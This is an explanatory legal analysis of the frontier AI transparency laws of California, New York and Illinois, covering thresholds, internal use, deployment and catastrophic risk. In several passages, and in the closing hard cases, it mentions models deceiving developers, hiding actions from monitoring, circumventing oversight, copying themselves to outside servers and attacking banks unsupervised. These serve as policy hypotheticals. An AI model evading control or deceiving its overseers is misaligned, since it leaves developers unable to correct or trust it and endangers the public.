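# How State Frontier AI Transparency Laws Treat Internal Use, Model Deception and Self-Improving AI

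## The three state laws and whom they cover

Three American states have frontier AI transparency laws, which require the companies that build the most advanced AI models to disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois's is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). New York and Illinois followed California's text, so the three laws' central definitions match almost word for word.

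All three laws rely mainly on disclosure. A company must write, publish and follow its own rules for handling catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new model and notify a state agency when certain dangerous events occur. The laws set no minimum level of safety for models, and no state official approves a model before its release.

### How the laws arose

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. As Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026), the bill included a "kill switch" for AI models, and Newsom returned to that idea two years later in an order to state agencies.

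After the veto, a group of experts whom Newsom had convened, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, took up the work. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the group's March 2025 draft recommended requiring AI companies to disclose risks and vulnerabilities, having an independent third party evaluate models, protecting whistleblowers, and studying whether the government needs a system for receiving reports of harmful models. Newsom released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on June 17, 2025. Three weeks later, Wiener announced amendments that incorporated the recommendations into SB 53, a bill already before the legislature. The press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, repeated the report's motto, "trust, but verify".

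*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind that motto. AI changes so quickly that regulating early may lock in a policy that does not work, while regulating late may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because the companies hold most of the technical expertise, legislators trust them to design their own safeguards but give government bodies some ways to check their claims.

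Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill and that it had lost safety and liability provisions before becoming law.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished its law, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December 19, after lawmakers agreed to amend it in the new year. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amending bill was introduced on January 6, 2026, and passed its second chamber on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

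The amendments replaced the original article with one that closely resembles California's act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The rewrite drops the original's ban on large developers deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also drops the annual independent audit and a section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers who raised safety concerns. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The original defined large developers by their spending on computing (over $100 million in all, with over $5 million of it going to one frontier model), while the rewrite uses their revenue.

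*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still attributes to New York a $100 million threshold for computing costs and a 100-person threshold for catastrophic harm, although the March rewrite had removed both.

Illinois's bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026 and the House 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Illinois kept most of California's wording and added the annual audit that New York had dropped, becoming the first state to mandate one.

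Lawyers describe the three acts differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork. "National standard" fits better as a description of whom the laws cover, because the thresholds are the same in all three states. A compliance officer may prefer "patchwork", because the deadlines, filings and audits differ.

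### The compute test and the revenue test

The three enacted laws use two tests, one of computing power and one of revenue. Both tests appear in the California act, as copied in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by AGORA, an archive of AI laws; in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

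Under the computing test, a frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system that only forecasts the weather would probably not qualify as a foundation model, however much computing its training took.

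The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the model becomes a frontier model during reinforcement learning.

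A company is a frontier developer once it has trained a frontier model, or has begun training a model with the intention of using enough computing power to make it one. Coverage therefore starts before the model is finished, and applies even if the company never sells access to it.

The laws generally do not cover customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models fall outside the definition. The answer is less clear for companies that further train someone else's frontier model, and Cooley advises them to check whether the law applies to them. The California and New York definitions seem to exclude most of these companies, since they refer to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and ordinary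 fine-tuning uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. But the definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with later changes and does not state who must have carried out the original run, so it is arguable that these companies are covered.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. New York's original act covered models made by knowledge distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, but the rewrite removed that clause. A developer now owes no transparency report on a capable small model distilled from a frontier model, so long as the small one stays under 10^26 operations. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each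 year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions.

Large frontier developers have heavier duties than other frontier developers. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory inside a big corporate group counts as large. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up that earned $100 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 does not become large until January 1, 2027, whatever models it trains before then. Money from investors does not count as revenue.

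METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers the laws cover. The statutes treat location differently, though it matters little for companies of that size. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. California's act has no territorial clause, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that a state law does not apply outside the state.

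### The main duties

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk (in brief, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion in property). It must publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it deploys the model, which roughly means releasing it to outsiders. It must send the state a confidential internal-use summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This summary covers any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within a fixed time. There are four kinds, which include certain losses of control and certain deceptions by a model. California and Illinois also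 provide whistleblower protection, which bars the developer from retaliating against employees with safety responsibilities who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act.

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have only some of these duties. Their transparency reports need only give the company's website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, and none may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The framework and internal-use summary requirements apply only to large developers.

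In the two states that have whistleblower protections, they apply to all frontier developers but cover only a narrow set of employees. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 had reduced the number of eligible people. The enacted law defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and has no such role must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects any employee who reports a legal violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

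The general penalty clauses in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report a critical safety incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under those clauses.

### Where the laws differ, and when they start

The enacted texts differ on the following points.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
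|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving agency | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
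| Independent audit | None | None | Every year for large frontier developers, from 2028 |
| Registration of large frontier developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every year, with a share of the agency's costs |
| Maximum civil penalties | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
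| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |

The 24-hour reports go to the authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. The ordinary deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If engineers find alarming logs and need two weeks to confirm what happened, the New York and Illinois deadlines may well pass before they finish.

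New York's office may write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so the state could require more disclosures without new legislation. Cooley finds no similar grant of authority in California's act.

In December 2026, only California's duties are in force. Large frontier developers there must already provide a framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports, and the whistleblower rules also apply. All of New York's duties begin on January 1, 2027. Most of Illinois's begin the same day, because the text applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit. The Illinois duties that begin in 2027 cover transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports, whistleblower protection and disclosure statements. A company that first qualifies as large after the 2028 date has 90 days before its audit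 duty begins.

Because of this staging, Illinois will require large developers in 2027 to summarize risk assessments made under a framework, a year before it requires them to have a framework. This should make little practical difference, since a company subject to California's act will already have one.

The public will get information about incidents more slowly. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized, aggregated reports every year beginning January 1, 2027. New York's office begins reporting in 2028, and Illinois's agency has until January 1, 2029.

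California may change its own law before those reports accumulate. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that go well beyond disclosure. They call for state-set safety standards, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and authority to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has not enacted them. Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI, safety rules* (2026) reports that Newsom plans an executive order that would let agencies implement new AI regulations faster, including laws that have yet to pass.

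### Internal use, deception and self-improvement

Three developments in AI test laws of this design. The first is internal use, in which a company runs its own frontier model for its own work, such as writing software, whether or not it also sells the model. The second is that models may deceive their developers, for example by hiding actions from monitoring systems. The third is that companies increasingly pursue self-improvement, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Self-improvement is recursive when each generation of systems speeds up development of the next.

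A law that depends on product release could miss all of these. The transparency report, the main public account of an individual model, is due only when the developer deploys the model. If a company trained a frontier model, kept it in-house for a year and used it to design the next one, no transparency report would be due during that year. If the model deceived the engineers supervising it, no customer could notice. By the time the company released the successor and published a report on it, the model that did much of the design work might be out of use and never have had a public report.

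A developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The internal-use summary serves the same purpose, and a model deceiving its developer can count as a critical safety incident. But none of the three acts includes self-improvement in its definitions or list of duties, and Ziosi and colleagues list recursive self-improvement among the challenges California has yet to meet.

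The revenue test creates another gap. The duties aimed at internal use apply only to large frontier developers, and a company usually needs substantial sales to qualify as large. A well-funded laboratory that kept its models to itself, sold almost nothing and had no high-revenue affiliate could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations without having to produce a framework or an internal-use summary. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but those rules also have limits. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI in 2026.

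## Internal use and deployment in the statutes

A company's duty to inform the public about a particular model depends mainly on the definition of "deploy". Under California's act, in AGORA's copy, a developer deploys a frontier model when it gives a "third party" access to it, whether to run the model, change it, copy it or build it into other software. The rewritten New York act, on the New York State Senate's website, has the same definition. So does the act published by the Illinois General Assembly, except for one word added to an exception.

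A developer can make a model available without selling it. A free chatbot, paid access for other companies' software and a public download of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would all count, and one outside customer is enough. Whether a model has been deployed depends largely on the meaning of "third party", which the acts do not define. In ordinary legal usage a company's employees are not third parties to it, so a developer can give a model to ten thousand of its own staff without deploying it.

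The transparency report is due only on deployment, so a developer does not have to produce one for a model it never offers to outsiders, no matter how capable the model is or how long staff use it. Even the shortest version of the report must include a release date, which a purely internal model does not have.

### The exception for developing and evaluating a model

Giving a model to a third party is not deployment if the transfer is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A company can therefore send an unreleased model to outside safety testers, or to a contractor that rates its answers for use in training, without having to produce a report. This is practical because a large developer's report covers the involvement of outside evaluators, who need the model before the report is written.

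The word "primary" leaves room for dispute. A bank in an early-access program might report faults to the developer while also using the model to process loan applications, and whether the exception applies would depend on which purpose dominates. Illinois adds "researching" to the exception, which more clearly covers a university team that studies how a model works internally without helping to build or evaluate it.

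The exception covers only work on the shared model itself. Suppose a company gives an outside firm access to model A, and the firm uses it to write training software for model B. The firm is neither developing nor evaluating model A, so on a literal reading the company has deployed model A and must publish a report. If the company's own engineers used model A for the same work, the company would not have to publish one.

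### Provisions that reach internal use

Five provisions in each act directly mention internal use or unreleased models. Three of them are items that a large developer must cover in its frontier AI framework, and these are numbered here as in California's act.

- Item 4 concerns how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of "the decision" to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".
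- Item 7 concerns the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer, whether by insiders or outsiders.
- Item 10 concerns how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".
- The internal-use summary covers the developer's assessments of that same risk.
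- The state's form for critical safety incidents has a field for whether the incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model".

Some broader provisions also apply to models that never leave the company. The definition of catastrophic risk covers harm from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". Developers must report critical safety incidents involving any of their frontier models, released or not. New York and Illinois bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must name the company, its offices, its major owners and its contacts. It need not list the company's models, but both acts let the agency ask for further information, which could probably include such a list.

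The framework items regulate companies indirectly. Item 4 requires a company to describe how it reviews risks before its staff start using a model, and then to do what it has described. It does not require the company to test the model at that point. A company could address item 4 by promising a full set of capability tests before any wide internal use, or by promising that a senior manager will read the existing test results. New York requires somewhat more than the other two states, since its frameworks must describe the company's approach "in detail".

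### How much internal use is "extensive"

None of the three acts defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, treat the word as the critical ambiguity in the California and New York laws. They compared four sets of rules as of January 2026: SB 53, the RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They closely read the legal texts, so their findings concern what the rules require, not how companies behave. They asked whether each set covers models that a company uses only internally, whether it keeps up with models that change continuously, and whether it lets regulators find out which internal models exist.

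The paper found gaps on all three points in all four sets of rules, though it described the two state laws as the most explicit about internal use. Its account of the RAISE Act matches the amended text Hochul signed that March. Illinois later copied the phrase "use it extensively internally", so the same criticism applies to its law.

Kwon and Casper mention that "extensively" might refer to how long or how much staff use a model, how far the company has connected it to other systems, or how much the company relies on its output. The same model's use can be extensive by one of these measures but not by another.

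If forty employees spend a week running a new model through thousands of test tasks, that is probably not extensive use. The volume is high, but the period is short and the company does not yet rely on the results for its ordinary work. The structure of item 4 also supports this reading, because it calls for a review of assessments before extensive use begins, and the company needs to run tests to have any assessments to review. A company that kept "evaluating" a model for six months while engineers used code the model wrote in their products would have a much weaker argument.

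A coding assistant for all staff is the easiest case because its use is extensive by every measure, but it can be hard to tell when that use became extensive. Thirty engineers might try the assistant in February, three hundred in April and three thousand in June, without anyone formally approving a company-wide launch. Item 4 concerns a review made as part of "the decision" to use a model extensively, and in this case there may be no single decision. Kwon and Casper make the same point about internal models generally, which companies may move from experimenting with to routinely relying on with no clear moment of deployment.

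A model that launches training runs is harder to classify. It may have few users, perhaps one team of five people, but it controls expensive computers and influences the company's next models, so integration and reliance are both high. A company that wanted to avoid the review could measure use by the number of users, while a regulator concerned with catastrophic risk would look at what the model can do without a person's approval. The statutory wording supports either reading, though the regulator's fits the purpose of the acts better.

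Sharing a model with an affiliate or a contractor may not count as internal use. The acts include affiliates when adding up a group's revenue, but they do not specify whether an affiliate is a third party. If a developer gives its model to a sister company that runs a cloud business, the sister company's separate legal identity suggests that this is deployment, and the developer would have to publish a report. But the revenue test treats the group as one business, which suggests that the use is internal and that any report would go only to the state.

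A contractor who works at the developer's offices on its accounts is arguably part of its internal operations. An outside firm that runs the model on its own computers to build payroll software looks like a third party. If that firm instead spent months helping develop the model, the exception would keep the arrangement from counting as deployment, but the firm's use might not be "internal" either. The duty to report critical safety incidents would still apply, but the internal-use summary might not cover the firm's work.

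The word "extensive" limits only item 4, so it matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest when they describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. Item 10 and the internal-use summary apply to internal use of any extent. A company that decided its training-run model was not in extensive use could skip the review its framework promises under item 4, but it would still have to manage the risk under item 10 and include any assessment in its summary to the state.

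### One model from January to September

Suppose a large frontier developer operating in all three states finishes training a frontier model in January 2027. All its research staff use the model from February 1, and the company releases it to customers on September 1. It sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter. By then all three acts are in effect.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Owed to the public | Owed to the states |
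|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training ends | Nothing about this model; the company's general framework is already online | Nothing about this model; New York and Illinois already hold statements identifying the company |
| February 1 | All research staff start using the model | Nothing about this model | Nothing yet, but the company must carry out any review its framework promises before extensive internal use |
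| March 31 and June 30 | Two quarters end | Nothing about this model | A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| September 1 | The company releases the model | A transparency report, on or before this date | No separate filing for the release; the next summary is due on September 30 |

The public therefore gets the first required document about the model seven months after staff begin using it, while the states get a summary that might cover it after two months. If the company never released the model, the states would keep receiving summaries, but the company would never have to publish the transparency report. If the company were below the revenue threshold, no state would receive summaries, and the public would get only the short form of the report in September.

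The public could see an indirect sign earlier. If the company materially changed its framework in February to allow wider internal use, it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, though it would not have to name the model that prompted the change.

A critical safety incident would get information to the states sooner, but not to the public. If the company discovered one on May 10, it would have to report it to New York and Illinois by May 13 and to California by May 25, and the report would include the incident's connection with internal use. These reports are exempt from the states' public records laws. The first annual summaries that could include the incident, with names removed, are due in January 2028, four months after the model's release.

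The September report would not have to say when staff started using the model or what they used it for. Whether it would have to cover the risks of that use is less clear. A large developer must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it made of the model under its framework, and the framework must address internal use, so a literal reading would include assessments of internal use. The company could reply that the acts provide a separate, confidential channel for those assessments.

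The model's internal version may also differ from the one in the report. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which are trained to comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to edit the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Employees may be able to change the instructions that govern a model's behavior. A report on the September product could accurately describe a model that refuses dangerous requests, even though research staff had spent seven months working with a version that did not.

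### Models that change between reports

The timeline assumes the model stays the same from February to September, which is unlikely. Customers want a product that behaves consistently, so companies tend to release distinct versions. Kwon and Casper argue that companies don't face this pressure with internal models. Staff can keep training a model on the company's own code, connect it to more tools, make it work with other models, or copy it and adapt each copy to a different job.

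Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day in February through fine-tuning, new tools and changes in how staff use it. By March its abilities may be substantially different, although the company judged each change too small to matter. A quarterly summary would eventually fall due, but they compare such reports to "periodic snapshots of moving targets".

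They trace the problem partly to the developer's power to decide what counts as a substantial modification. The acts do grant that power, since item 6 of the framework covers how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. But item 6 refers only to the transparency report, which is required only when a model is deployed. A model used only internally would need no public report, even after a change the developer considered substantial. Stricter criteria for modifications would therefore not solve the problem for internal models unless the acts also required an internal disclosure when those criteria were met.

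The acts also cover adapted copies. Since the 10^26 count includes the original training run, a specialized copy of a frontier model is normally a frontier model too. If a company made six such copies, item 10 would apply to all six. But the acts do not require six separate assessments, and the company could assess the original and treat the copies as equivalent.

### How earlier bills treated a developer's own use

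Two earlier bills set the boundary elsewhere. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, did not define "deploy". Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), several duties applied before a developer used a covered model for any purpose beyond training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. The developer first had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it.

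SB 1047 would also have forbidden such use if it carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes this as a ban on "releasing or using" dangerous models. However, the developer's duty to submit an annual statement of compliance to the Attorney General would not have covered purely internal models, since it applied only while the model, or a version of it, was in commercial or public use or available for it.

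New York's legislature reached a similar result in June 2025 by defining "deploy" more broadly. In AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the word means "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to third parties. The definition excluded training or developing that model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. A company could have used one model to grade another without deploying the first. Giving staff a coding assistant for ordinary product work would have been deployment. As worded, the definition would also have covered using one model to develop a different one.

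Under either bill, the company in the 2027 example would have faced its main safety duties for the model in February instead of September, assuming the research staff used the model for more than its own development and testing. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have required the company to have a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards in place before February 1. The company would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, send it to two state offices and keep records of its tests. It could not have let staff start using the model if their use would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The public would still not have seen the test results in February, because the bill did not require the company to publish them.

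The March 2026 rewrite replaced this definition with California's, removing internal use from the meaning of "deploy" nine months before New York's act was due to take effect. But it also added the confidential summary and the framework items on internal use, neither of which was in the June 2025 version.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. One of them replaced this requirement with confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The public's seven-month wait in the example is therefore partly the result of a late compromise.

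### Whether the boundary should be sharper

The main argument for leaving "extensively" undefined is that testing and use overlap. When researchers ask a model to analyze an experiment, they get useful work from it and also learn where it fails. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that no clean line separates the two, and that a badly placed one could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. If every trial by a few engineers required a formal review, a laboratory might run fewer trials, including trials of safety methods. A numerical limit would also invite evasion, since companies would have an incentive to stop at 99 users if the rule applied at 100.

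Loose wording also suits laws that rely on companies to write their own rules. A developer can define "extensive use" in its framework to fit its operations, and it must then comply with that definition. The weakness is that a company can choose a narrow definition and still comply.

Kwon and Casper reply that legislators do not need to separate testing from use. A duty could instead depend on whether the company relies on the model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with reduced safeguards. Alternatively, the requirements could apply once the total computing power used to run the model passes a set threshold. They note that the first approach would rely on companies' own reports, which regulators would have little chance to check, while a computing threshold would be easier to verify but might not track risk.

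The choice of test affects which of the hard cases are covered. A test based on function would cover both the coding assistant and the model that launches training runs. It might also cover the week of evaluation if staff were testing a helpful-only version, which has reduced safeguards. A computing limit could miss the more dangerous model. Suppose 3,000 employees each use a coding assistant to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) a day, while 20 copies of the training-run model process five million each. The assistant then handles 3 billion tokens a day and the training-run model 100 million. If the two need similar computing power per token, the assistant would reach any given limit 30 times sooner, although the training-run model has more control over the company's systems.

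The concern about burdening research was stronger against SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, where crossing the line could make a use illegal. Under the enacted laws, crossing it leads to a review that the company designed itself. A clearer trigger would add little work for a company that already reviews models before wide internal use, since it would mostly have to write down when it does so. A functional test with an express exemption for short evaluations would probably handle the cases above better than the present wording, although regulators would still depend on what companies told them.

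New York's office could try this through rulemaking, without a new law. California has no equally direct route. Its Department of Technology reviews definitions each year, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "deploy" or "extensively".

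## What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties that apply to internal use concern what the acts call catastrophic risk. The term sets the scope of the framework, the internal-use summary and the risk assessments in a large developer's transparency report. A company can omit any danger outside the definition from these documents, however serious it is. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident also depend on the term, as do much of the whistleblower protection and the ban on misleading statements. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, describes the Illinois act's obligations as "organized around" the concept.

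A few duties apply whether or not a risk counts as catastrophic. They include the short form of the transparency report, the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, and incident reports when someone dies or is injured because of stolen model weights or a loss of control.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three states' definitions "virtually identical". Each covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three listed things in that incident.

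### The developer's activity and its link to the harm

The acts define neither "foreseeable" nor "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. The acts also set no minimum probability. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help cause an attack that kills 100,000 people. The company's lawyer could call that risk immaterial because the attack will almost certainly never happen. A regulator could reply that the expected toll is ten deaths a year and that the attack would be enormously harmful if it happened.

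Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that employees would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, not just a good-faith concern. The act's standard is somewhat lower than that. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so an employee who reasonably overestimates its likelihood is still protected.

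The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. A model that breaks out of its test environment during training poses a risk from development, and weights that thieves could copy from a server pose a risk from storage. If a company's own coding agent attacked a power utility, the harm would come from use. Deployment requires a third party, but "development" and "use" do not, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk even if no outsider has access to it.

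This breadth appears deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the September hearing, *SB 53* (2025), supports the internal-use summaries because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. For example, if a terrorist releases a pathogen, a company whose model supplied the missing steps may have contributed materially to the deaths, even though the terrorist caused them directly. New York's act, as published on the New York State Senate's website, preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. That would help a company defend itself after a disaster, but it would not excuse the company from assessing the risk beforehand.

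### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The threshold is "more than" 50 people, so an incident with exactly 50 deaths would not meet it. As the text is worded, deaths and serious injuries seem to count toward the same total, so an incident that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would qualify. Casualties and financial damage are separate tests that cannot be combined, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would meet neither.

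Property can be tangible or intangible, so it includes data and software as well as buildings. A cyberattack that destroyed records worth $1.2 billion would pass the threshold. All three acts exclude a fall in the value of equity, so an attack that ruined $200 million of equipment and took $5 billion off the victim's market value would not pass.

It is less clear whether lost income counts. A factory that shuts for a month may lose sales without losing any property. An earlier committee analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a July 16 hearing, describes a version of the bill that counted damage to "rights in money or property". That phrase would have given lawyers a better argument for including lost income than the enacted wording does.

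### The three listed behaviors

The same harm can fall inside or outside the definition depending on what the model did. The committee traces the list to advice from the governor's working group, which told legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies posed. The committee explains that a search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide a person through making a new pathogen.

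Only one listed behavior, expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, plainly covers a model following a human's instructions. The acts do not define "expert-level", but the term probably covers correcting a user's failed experiments and presumably does not cover reciting a textbook chapter.

The second behavior is a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, carried out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The July version of SB 53 was broader, according to the July analysis. It covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and for other serious crimes it required only "limited human intervention". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that under the enacted text, a cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs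 is outside the definition at any scale. If a criminal gang used a model to write the code for an attack that shut down hospitals and killed 200 people, this clause would not apply, though it probably would if the gang let the model choose the hospitals and carry out the attacks alone.

The crime test also leaves out many accidents. If a hospital relied on a frontier model to set drug doses and an error killed 60 patients in one night, the deaths would probably not count, even though they exceed the threshold. A person who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault, and the model did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control.

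The third behavior is evading the control of the developer or user. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that SB 53 was the first of the state bills to add loss of control. The acts do not explain what counts as evasion. A model that copied itself to an outside server would surely qualify. A model that kept working for ten minutes after being told to stop might have evaded control or might only have had a software fault.

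### What the definition excludes

Three exclusions remove risks that would otherwise qualify.

- Information is excluded if people can already get much the same content from a public source that is not itself a foundation model. A company could rely on this if its model repeated a published paper. It would have more trouble if the model assembled instructions from forty papers, because the public could find the pieces but not the combination.
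- Lawful activity of the federal government is excluded. Luskin criticizes this with the example of atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but caused deaths and lasting damage to health. The exclusion does not extend to state or foreign governments.
- Harm that a model causes in combination with other software is excluded if the model did not contribute materially. This adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it reassures developers whose models are a minor component of someone else's product.

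### Four hard cases

Suppose an unsupervised internal model breaks into three banks over two months and causes $400 million in damage at each, for a total of $1.2 billion. The behavior and the total damage both qualify, so the outcome depends on whether the three break-ins count as a "single incident". The July version of SB 53 covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would easily have covered this case. A company would argue that the legislature deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" to exclude such cases. The attorney general could answer that one model exploiting one flaw under one instruction is a single incident with three victims, and could cite the clause in California's act requiring courts to construe it liberally.

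Even if the company won that argument, it would have to keep assessing the model, because the definition concerns what might happen. After the first break-in, the company would have to consider whether the next could cost over $1 billion. Three losses of $400 million would be good evidence that it could.

Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server and runs there for two days, doing nothing else, before engineers delete it. It has evaded control, and the definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" even if no harm has occurred. The company would stress that the model did nothing harmful. A regulator would look at what the model could have done in those two days, including whether it had the skill to attack other systems. The escape would probably pose a catastrophic risk if the model could break into power grids, but might not if the model were weak. Whether the company must report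 the escape is a separate question, because critical safety incidents have their own tests.

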